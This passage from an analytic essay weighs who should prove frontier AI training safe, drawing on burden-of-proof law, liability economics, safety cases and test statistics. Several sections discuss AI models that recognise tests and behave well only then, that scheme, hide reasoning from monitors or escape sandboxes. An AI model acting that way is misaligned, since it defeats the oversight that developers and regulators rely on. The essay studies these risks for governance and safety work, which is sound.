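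When the value is close enough to zero, Kaivanto gives the innovation a red light, and officials should stop it without waiting for better science. The innovation gets a green light when the value is large enough and an amber light when the value is in between, in which case officials wait and monitor.

The answer depends on the measure and on any new dangers it creates. When governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, some of the replacements turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals, and some contributed to global warming. Counting such side effects makes a ban less likely. Officials considering a halt to frontier training would likewise have to count the danger from a less careful rival.

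Kaivanto's reconciliation doesn't cover the strongest versions of either principle. Someone who treats *L* as infinite, as Taleb and colleagues do, can't trade it against *B*, and neither can someone who thinks speculative harms should never hold back innovation.

The method doesn't work well for frontier models either. Officials can apply it only if they can list the consequences of each error, and Kaivanto thinks they can't do this for a general-purpose model, because careful, careless and malicious people could use the model in countless ways. For the same reason, he doesn't think the method can justify putting such models through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised small-scale trials of new products.

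Kaivanto's model also helps explain why people disagree so sharply about AI. As evidence becomes less able to distinguish dangerous innovations from safe ones, the amber range shrinks, and it disappears when the evidence can't distinguish them at all. A small disagreement about expected losses is then enough to put people at opposite extremes. Those who expect slightly greater losses from false alarms than from missed dangers will want to remove every restriction on AI, and those who expect the reverse will want to shut it down.

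## Who should have to produce the evidence

People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still agree about who should supply the evidence. The developer has the model, the training data, the test results and the staff who understand them. A regulator or a citizen sees only what the developer discloses, so it seems wasteful to ask anyone but the developer to investigate the training run.

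American courts give this argument some weight. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a textbook chapter from Carolina Academic Press, lists possession of the evidence among the factors that determine who bears a burden, and quotes the Supreme Court's rule that a litigant ordinarily need not establish "facts peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". But in Brian Schaffer's case, the Court left the burden on the parents even though it recognized that school districts know more than parents do, partly because Congress had given parents a right to see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. A legislature could likewise give an AI regulator access to the model instead of moving the burden.

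*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* offers a formula for the cheapest arrangement, using "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. Both sides in its model know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other side presents nothing. Applied to a training run, the formula puts the burden on the critics if

(chance the run is dangerous) × (critics' cost of showing it) < (chance it is safe) × (developer's cost of showing it)

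Suppose the chance of danger is 2%, the developer could show safety for $5 million, and the critics could show danger for $50 million. If the critics had the burden of proof, they would have evidence to present only 2% of the time, for an expected cost of $1 million. The developer would have evidence to present 98% of the time, for an expected cost of $4.9 million. The critics should therefore bear the burden, even though their evidence costs ten times as much. At these odds, the developer should bear it only if its evidence costs less than 1/49 as much as the critics'.

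Critics can't test a model they don't have access to, however much they spend. The formula also leaves out the harm from a wrong decision, which could far outweigh the cost of any test.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, argues that when a dispute concerns one side's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other side gives the first side the strongest reason to behave well. Courts often do this, as when an accident victim has to prove that the defendant was negligent.

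For example, suppose a careless developer faces a $100 million penalty, and proving that it was careful would cost $10 million. If the developer bears the burden of proof, being careful saves it only $90 million, because it still has to pay for the proof. If the state bears the burden, being careful saves the developer the full $100 million. But this assumes that the state can get the evidence to catch a careless developer. If it can't, a careless developer pays no penalty.

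Much of the evidence about a frontier model doesn't exist until somebody pays to create it. Parisi, Pi and Guerra note in *Access to Evidence in Private International Law* that rules about burdens and disclosure affect how much potential injurers invest in evidence before an accident. A developer that will lose unless it has good evidence has a reason to keep logs and invent better tests, while one that only has to hand over what it already has may prefer not to look for problems. This incentive is probably a better argument for putting the burden on the developer than the low cost of presenting files it already holds.

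### Evidence from someone who wants a particular answer

A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model wants permission to use it, and can mislead a regulator without lying. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain test and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. In the earlier example of a run with a 1% chance of catastrophe, officials needed evidence that was at least five times as likely if the run was safe as if it was dangerous. A pass on this test is ten times as likely, so one pass would be enough.

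If the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and reports only the best result, a dangerous model has a 65% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A safe model is then only about 1.5 times as likely as a dangerous one to produce the reported pass, and officials should stop the run.

If a developer runs ten tests and reports only one, a regulator that knows about all ten can assume that the other nine results were bad, which gives the developer a reason to show any that were good. But the regulator can't draw this conclusion if it doesn't know how many tests there were. It could require developers to register each test before running it, though a developer could still try the test privately first.

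Letting the developer decide when to stop testing is a problem even if it reports all its results honestly. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research, publishes everything it finds, and benefits from approval whether its product is good or bad. They apply the model mainly to new drugs. If the company can make one take-it-or-leave-it request for approval, it stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough to be approved.

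Suppose testing AI models costs nothing, 1,000 out of every 100,000 models are dangerous, and a regulator will approve any model estimated to have at most a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. The developer tests each model until that estimated chance falls to 0.2% or the model proves dangerous. The regulator therefore approves all 99,000 safe models and about 198 dangerous ones, which make up 0.2% of the approvals. About a fifth of the dangerous models get through, even though nobody has hidden anything and every approval meets the standard.

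The regulator can prevent this by committing in advance to a stricter standard. If research is free and delay does no harm, the company then finds out everything, so there are no missed dangers or false alarms. When research is expensive, the regulator should commit to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise insist on at the end, because a company that expects endless requests for more evidence gives up sooner, which is worse for both sides.

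High costs can reverse the ranking. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research or delay is costly enough, society does better when the company decides when to stop the research. The company pays for the research and ignores what the regulator would gain from it, so it abandons some good products too early, and a stricter standard makes it abandon more. The regulator ignores the company's gain from approval and may insist on too much evidence. This finding is a serious argument against a very demanding reversed burden.

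It applies less well to frontier training, where the research itself may be dangerous. Henry and Ottaviani also consider a regulator that takes the cost of research into account, and so may set a standard strict enough to deter companies from investigating unpromising products. They connect this to concern about recruiting patients for drug trials. An AI regulator could reason similarly about tests during which a model might escape.

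In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) asks how strong the evidence should be before a tribunal prohibits something. For licences and other decisions about future conduct, his answer resembles the threshold formula. The tribunal should weigh the consequences of wrongly allowing the conduct against those of wrongly prohibiting it, as a doctor weighs the risks before recommending surgery. When a court punishes past conduct, the standard matters mainly because it affects how people behave beforehand. A high standard deters less harm, while a low one may discourage useful activity. A state could therefore reasonably require weaker evidence to stop a run than to make a company pay after an accident, or the other way round.

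Kaplow leaves aside who must produce the evidence. The example of the ten tests suggests that who produces it affects how strong it is, because a pass is much weaker evidence when the developer has picked it. If so, the developer should pay for the evidence and give access to the model, but somebody else should choose the tests and decide when to stop testing.

### Freedom to act, with liability for harm

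A classical liberal could accept that developers know the most and still object to making them prove anything in advance. The liberal alternative is to let them train what they like and make them pay for any harm. They would then have a reason to use their knowledge to prevent harm, and no official would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares two versions of this rule. Under strict liability, injurers pay for all the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. If injurers can pay in full and courts make no mistakes, injurers will take the right precautions under either rule. But a company that is careful enough to avoid liability for negligence pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may carry out too many runs.

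*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to administer.

An AI developer's superior knowledge seems at first to favour liability over regulation, because a regulator that knows less may demand useless precautions and overlook the ones that matter. That knowledge is therefore a reason to leave decisions about precautions to the developer, as well as a reason to make it produce the evidence. Which is better depends on whether the threat of having to pay damages gives the developer enough reason to decide well. The developer's advantage is also limited, because before a training run it doesn't know what the model will be able to do either, and a government may know more about who is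 trying to make biological weapons.

Whether anyone would sue depends on the harm. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's tax advice knows which company made the chatbot. The victims of an engineered virus may never learn that whoever made it had help from an AI model, let alone which one, and the proof may be in the AI developer's records.

Legislatures can make such suits easier. Parisi and Frezza, in *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence*, note that some jurisdictions presume negligence for certain wrongs and require defendants to prove they were careful. A proposed European AI Liability Directive was milder. According to Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, someone with a plausible claim could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the court would have presumed it had failed in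 its duty of care, unless it could show otherwise. Several member states doubted the directive was needed, and the European Commission abandoned it in February 2025.

*Preponderance of Evidence* offers some support for keeping the ordinary rule. In its model, potential injurers have the strongest incentive to be careful when courts ask whether negligence is more likely than not, even if the parties have unequal access to evidence and may distort it. However, that result concerns how courts should decide the cases that reach them, and some victims of AI may never get to court.

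Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody gets hurt. The saving is large for ordinary AI products, which thousands of companies build, but much smaller for frontier training, where a regulator would have only a handful of companies to supervise.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that it is generally better for the state to use both liability and regulation than to choose one, because regulators know too little about risks, and injurers may escape suits or be unable to pay.

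### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion, and its training run has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion. The developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $2 billion.

Now suppose better containment would cost $5 billion and reduce the chance of disaster to 0.2%. It would spare the public $16 billion in expected harm, but a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it, because it would save the company only $1.6 billion in expected payments.

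Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, and it can be less effective than a negligence rule. If the containment cost $1.8 billion, a company under strict liability still wouldn't buy it to save $1.6 billion. Under a negligence rule, buying it might count as taking due care, in which case the company would owe nothing even if disaster struck. Buying the containment would then save the company the full $2 billion, so it would have a reason to do so. Strict liability does have the advantage that courts don't need to decide how careful a frontier developer should be, which nobody has much experience judging.

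A legislature could require developers to insure themselves fully, which few would do voluntarily. Shavell describes a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover, and so pays for protection against $90,000 of losses that he would never have borne. Compulsory cover could work well if the insurer can observe the precautions. In the example, a fair premium would fall from $20 billion to $4 billion once the company installed the better containment, and the $16 billion saving would justify spending $5 billion. But the company would still bear a burden of proof, because it would have to convince the insurer that the containment worked.

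If the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones, insurance makes the problem worse, because the company no longer risks even its own assets. Someone would also have to be able to pay $2 trillion.

A firm that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause may still be able to pay a tax equal to the expected harm. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage by releasing pollution, so the tax would be $10,000. To tax a frontier training run this way, the state would need to know the probability of catastrophe, which is what people disagree about.

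Courts could instead impose punitive damages after near misses, meaning accidents that are small enough for the company to pay for but could have been much worse. In the example, the company would not pay for $18 billion of the expected harm. If the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident, punitive damages of $180 billion after each one would make up the difference, as long as the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent catastrophes. But a court would have to take nearly everything the company owned after an accident that might have hurt only a few people. The threat would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, and it would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without a near miss first.

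Liability can't deter a company from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Insurance wouldn't help either, because an insurer expects no claims after everyone is dead, so a competitive premium wouldn't include a charge for that risk. A tax could include one, since the company would pay in advance, but officials would have to put a price on extinction. The people who run the company would die too, but Binder's model suggests that this may not deter them.

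An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, argues that the ordinary legal tools all depend on a company being able to pay for harm afterwards. It therefore calls for federal licensing and independent evaluation before deployment. It also wants executives who override safety findings to be personally liable, with no reimbursement from their company or its insurers. Shavell likewise thinks that fear of prison may influence people who have too little money at stake. Personal penalties could make executives more careful about disasters that leave the courts standing, but only a rule that applies beforehand can deal with disasters that don't.

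### Will developers carry the burden voluntarily?

None of this would require new laws if developers reliably took on the burden of showing that their systems are safe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once came close to promising this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, so Anthropic still commits to producing evidence. But if that evidence doesn't show that its safeguards are adequate, Anthropic can now continue development because a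 competitor is close.

The argument for such an exception is the familiar one about less careful rivals. But Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and close competitors could all excuse themselves in the same way, like the five companies in the earlier example. The Common Dreams article, which doesn't discuss the policy change, calls this a standard collective-action problem and says the remedy is an agreement backed by law, monitoring and enforcement.

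OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, after the publication Transformer had prematurely headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). But both pauses followed containment failures. A developer that bore the burden of proof would have to stop whenever it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Pausing may also become more expensive. According to the Common Dreams article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is about $3.5 billion a month, which Anthropic would still owe during a pause, although it could use the computers to serve customers. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public. In its draft prospectus, according to a Reuters report cited in the article, the company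 warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning may help protect the company if shareholders sue, but it doesn't oblige the company to show anyone that the risk is acceptable.

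## What demonstrating safety would involve

A developer required to show that a risk was acceptable would need an accepted method for doing so, and most proposals for AI would use a safety case. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objectives are what the developer claims to have achieved, such as keeping a risk below a stated level. The scope is the set of conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence includes test results and audits, and the arguments explain why that evidence is good enough. Even a developer that has run every test asked of it still needs to explain why a system that passes those tests is safe.

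Reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. The method therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, even when a company adopts it voluntarily under a law that presumes liberty.

### A short safety case for one harm

Suppose a company has trained a model, M, and wants its employees to use it to write and run code. One danger is that M will attack computers outside the company. The company's main claim might be that the chance of M carrying out a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage is below 0.2%. This claim would cover the next three months, while employees use this version of M on the company's sealed computers.

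That claim covers one system, one setting and one period. If the company retrains M, connects it to the internet or wants to use it for a fourth month, it needs a new case. To support the claim, the company offers three sub-claims (all the figures are invented):

| Sub-claim | Highest chance claimed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| M won't attempt such an attack | 2% that it will | M attacked nothing in thousands of tests that gave it the opportunity |
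| If M tries, the sandbox will hold | 20% that it won't | Security engineers spent a month trying to break out and repaired every hole they found |
| If M gets out, staff will stop it in time | 25% that they won't | Staff stopped simulated attacks in most of a series of unannounced drills |

The argument linking them is that the harm happens only if all three protections fail. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.1%, which is below the limit. The company should also state its doubts, such as that M might have recognised the tests or that a real attack might be faster than the drills.

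The weakest step is the one from the test results to the first sub-claim. M might behave better because it is being tested, whereas a sandbox wouldn't hold better for that reason. If M recognised the tests and behaved well because of them, the results are weak evidence of what it will do at work. If the real chance that it attempts an attack is 50%, the overall risk is 2.5%, more than twelve times the limit. A model that hides its aims from testers would probably also hide them from the staff who monitor it. If the staff then failed to stop it three times out of four, the risk would be 7.5%, even though the sandbox was exactly as strong as the company said.

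Tests can also miss a danger without any deception. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that none of the tests before deployment had caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it let employees use the model again.

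### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that these rules didn't encourage companies to look for every danger in their own systems. A safety case makes the company responsible for finding the dangers and lets it choose how to deal with them. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

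In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments an AI developer might use for a model's safety into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it could cause one but won't (trustworthiness), or can rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible (deference). The case for M uses a trustworthiness argument for the first sub-claim and control arguments for the other two.

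The simplest of these arguments is that a model is unable to cause serious harm, but developers can no longer make this argument once their models become capable enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a model named Astra might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that the company's rules treat as especially dangerous. After that, OpenAI could hardly argue that Astra was incapable of a serious cyberattack, so any safety case would have to depend on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

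Another 2024 proposal, which Akash Wasil and colleagues named "affirmative safety", would have regulators set limits for particular risks and require the developers of high-risk AI to show that they are below those limits. The evidence would cover both the model and how the company is run, including its security and emergency plans. This would fully reverse the burden of proof, with the state choosing the standard. Buhl and colleagues asked only that developers begin writing safety cases and that governments consider using them to check compliance with any future rules.

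### The critique from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety and law at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about cases in which developers start with a finished model and argue that it's safe because testers found nothing wrong.

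They compare this with aircraft. Engineers test how aircraft cope with bird strikes, but planes are safe mainly because of careful decisions throughout their design. Nobody would accept an aircraft just because it hadn't crashed during tests. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this record doesn't support AI safety cases if they leave out what made the others work.

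They want developers to list the hazards, eliminate those they can and reduce the rest. Somebody responsible then has to accept the remaining risk, and the company has to record that decision. Suppose a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its pretraining data. The developer can't remove every relevant passage, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that this second kind of training reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A model that schemed in 0.5% of a million tasks would still do so 5,000 times, so someone would have to explain why that was acceptable.

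British safety regulation often requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop when the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues think this rule could help with AI, because even a negligible chance of extinction otherwise seems to count as an infinite risk. But the rule only determines when a developer has done enough to reduce a risk. If a 1% chance of extinction remained after every practicable precaution, a developer could satisfy the rule and go ahead. A law based on it would also need an upper limit on the remaining risk.

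The critique is right about what many AI safety cases lack, but the comparison with aircraft also shows why it is hard to provide. Aircraft engineers understand why one design is stronger than another. AI developers often don't know which of their training decisions made a model behave well, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for a model than for a wing. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for AI. Developers rely on tests partly because they have little else, but a reviewer can accept that explanation and still refuse to approve the model.

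### When the model doesn't exist yet

Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect all the others. But a company has to decide whether to start training long before it has any evidence from later stages. It could keep one case and update it at each decision, but its top claim would have to change.

When a company wants to release a model, it makes a claim about something it can test. Before training, its main claim might be that the sandbox will contain whatever the run produces before the next checkpoint, and that staff will notice if it misbehaves. At the checkpoint, engineers test a saved copy and decide whether the safety case still holds for the next stretch of training.

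In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The weakest part of a safety case based on smaller runs is the developer's prediction of how the larger model will behave. A small model might not try to escape because it lacks an ability that a larger one will have. The developer can reduce this problem by placing checkpoints closer together and leaving a margin for error. Buhl and colleagues include a margin in their sketch of a safety case for release. It allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and a new case is required when improvements exceed that allowance.

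OpenAI's rules once dealt mainly with finished models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that the company has released and, for some risks, models that it uses internally. The company's September guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

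The most detailed press account of those guidelines is by the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A case must cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of the run. Someone from another team then writes a dissent, setting out any flaws they find in the case and their own estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that invalidates the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

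On paper, this reversed burden of proof is demanding, because one unconvinced executive is enough to stop a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried especially about handling risks by listing them, which misses any risk not on the list, just as a law with a fixed list of harms misses the harms it leaves out.

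By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was arguing that companies should train frontier models with no live internet access. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed that every developer show it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

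Engineers can forecast a model's perplexity much better than its dangerous skills, which makes perplexity a convenient basis for a limit but a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a limit while its models became more dangerous. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

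### How strong the evidence must be

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, meaning it would cause a catastrophe if the developer went ahead. The developer has a test that wrongly flags 10% of safe models and catches 80% of dangerous ones.

Out of 100,000 models like this one, 1,000 would be dangerous and 99,000 safe. The test would pass 200 of the dangerous models and 89,100 of the safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 200 in 89,300 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.22%. If the test caught 95% of dangerous models, 50 of them would pass, and the chance would fall to about 0.06%.

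A test has to catch about 82% of dangerous models for a pass to bring the risk down to the illustrative 0.2% threshold used earlier. The weaker test catches slightly too few, and the better one catches more than enough.

The result also depends on how dangerous the reviewer thought the model was beforehand:

| Chance of danger before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 80% | After a pass, if the test catches 95% |
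|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 1.16% | 0.29% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 1.4% |

Two reviewers can therefore agree about a test and still disagree about the model. A reviewer who starts at 5% will want more evidence even after the model passes the better test.

Failing the test is far from conclusive. With the weaker test, 800 dangerous models and 9,900 safe ones would fail, so a model that fails still has a better than 90% chance of being safe. The developer will reasonably want to investigate the result before abandoning the model, and it should record the failure in the safety case.

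Combining tests can help a great deal. If the developer runs two of the weaker tests and their errors are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.05% chance of being dangerous. Combining tests also produces more false alarms, since 19% of safe models would fail at least one.

Someone also has to show that the test catches 95% of dangerous models. Engineers could train some models to misbehave on purpose and count how many the test catches. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of them, they would need to test 59 such models and catch every one (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). That's feasible for small models, but models trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than those that become dangerous by accident.

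If the risk limit were much lower, nobody could show by trying out a test that it was accurate enough to meet it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch used a limit of one in ten million per year. For a single pass to reduce a 1% risk to that level, a test that flags 10% of safe models could miss no more than about one in 112,000 dangerous models.

### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that a dangerous model cannot detect when it is being tested. Suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise the better test and behave safely during it. The test then catches 47.5% of dangerous models instead of 95%, and a pass lowers the risk only from 1% to about 0.59%. Even if only 14% of dangerous models recognised the test, a pass would leave the risk slightly above the 0.2% threshold. A second test of the same kind might add almost nothing, because a model that recognised the first would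 probably recognise the second.

OpenAI's guidelines call on developers to track whether models recognise tests and, according to The Indian Express, to set thresholds for when that recognition should block progress. Developers can count only the cases they notice, and the best place to look is often the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI recommends hiding that reasoning from the automated graders that score a model's work, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

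This source of evidence may be getting worse. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, had investigated why the reasoning of models in Astra's class had become harder to monitor.

A developer can also look for evidence outside tests. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations to examine its models and safeguards, as described in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is to check four claims about subversion, meaning secret work against the developer's intentions:

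1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These would make good sub-claims for a safety case. A model that recognised tests would directly undermine the second, but Apollo could still examine training records for the first and logs of ordinary work for the third. The logs would be limited evidence, because the model might not have had a worthwhile opportunity yet.

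The other reply is to depend less on the model's good behaviour. The company in the earlier example could assume that M will attempt an attack and rely on the sandbox and the staff to stop it. If staff still failed to stop a quarter of escapes, the chance of an escape would have to fall from 20% to below 0.8%. Containment that strong would cost more and might make M less useful. But engineers could test the containment by attacking it, and it wouldn't matter whether M knew about the test.

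### Arguing for a conclusion you already want

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers would find more problems if they set out to show that the system was dangerous.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They had treated the case largely as paperwork and missed the dangers that led to the fire. Feakins and colleagues use the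 term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided.

AI developers, with billions of dollars at stake, have at least as much reason to fool themselves. The obvious remedy is to pay somebody to argue that the system is unsafe. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases. That is a reason for caution about one format, but hardly a reason to do without an opposing argument. The dissent in OpenAI's guidelines serves much the same purpose.

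The value of a written dissent depends on whether employees feel free to write a damaging one. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Accounts of why OpenAI dismissed the researchers differ. Whatever the reason, a reviewer who reads a mild dissent now has to wonder whether its author was reassured or afraid of losing their job.

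That worry applies less to outside assessors. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This arrangement is better than self-assessment, though OpenAI still controls some of what the public can check.

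### Short timelines and burdens nobody can meet

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that if very powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to make safety cases that give high assurance. So far, events largely support him. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

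Companies have nevertheless accepted expense and delay for weaker assurance. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, and it accepted long delays to its research while it rebuilt its sandboxes. Such measures can be worthwhile even if they don't provide high assurance. In the earlier example, a mediocre test cut the risk by more than three-quarters.

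Greenblatt's claim is also about what companies will do, so someone who favours a reversed burden could treat it as a reason for a law. But passing a law would not produce a method for demonstrating safety that nobody has invented. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a regulator that insisted on high assurance might have to stop every frontier training run, or might give way and approve weak safety cases as though they were strong. A regulator would do better to make developers state how much confidence their evidence supports, and then decide openly whether that is enough.

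Feakins and colleagues also report Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases are bad for how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That's true of a case that engineers begin early and revise as they learn, but less so of one that a company writes in the week before a launch.

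A classical liberal could object that if nobody can make a convincing safety case for a frontier model, requiring one amounts to a ban. De Jasay thought that proving harmlessness was logically impossible. Showing that one risk is below 0.2% is logically possible, but a developer who can't do it in practice would still have to stop its business.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, thinks the public can expect AI companies to guarantee that their training won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if the guarantee is hard to give, the companies have to solve that problem. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if the company could easily pay for it and did, but he thinks unbounded damage could be very different. On this view, it can be fair to require a guarantee that is very hard to give when the alternative is to expose strangers to a risk of harm that nobody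 could compensate them for.

Supporters of the burden can add that a developer's failure to make a convincing case is some evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose developers can make a convincing case for 60% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and its developer tries and fails to make the case, the chance rises to about 2.2%. An official who would have hesitated to stop the model at 1% now has a stronger reason to stop it.

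However, this reply works only if developers of safe models usually succeed. If they could make a convincing case for just 1% of safe models and for no dangerous ones, a failure would leave the chance that a model is dangerous at about 1%, where it started. The reply is therefore weakest when few developers can demonstrate safety, which is when the objection is strongest. If every developer fails, that shows the method or the standard is out of reach, but it gives almost no evidence about which models are dangerous.

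A legislature in that position should admit that it is imposing a ban and defend it as one, which it may be able to do if it thinks the danger is great enough. Under a reversed burden, unlike a permanent ban, developers would still know what they had to show to have the ban lifted, and they would have a strong reason to pay for the research. That advantage disappears if the standard is so strict or vague that no research could satisfy it.

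## What happened when other industries moved the burden

Chemical and drug companies have worked both with and without the burden of showing that their products are safe. Their history offers some evidence about whether that burden gets the research done and what drawbacks it has.

### The old American rule for chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) let American companies keep making the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk". A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA in advance but didn't have to test it first. If the agency took no action within about 90 days, the company could begin production.

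According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the act also generally left EPA with the slow and costly work of obtaining data on existing chemicals. EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after determining that testing was warranted, either by the chemical's risks or by how much of it companies made and how many people it reached. EPA therefore often needed some evidence about a chemical before it could order the tests that would provide more. By 2005, it had required tests of fewer than 200 chemicals.

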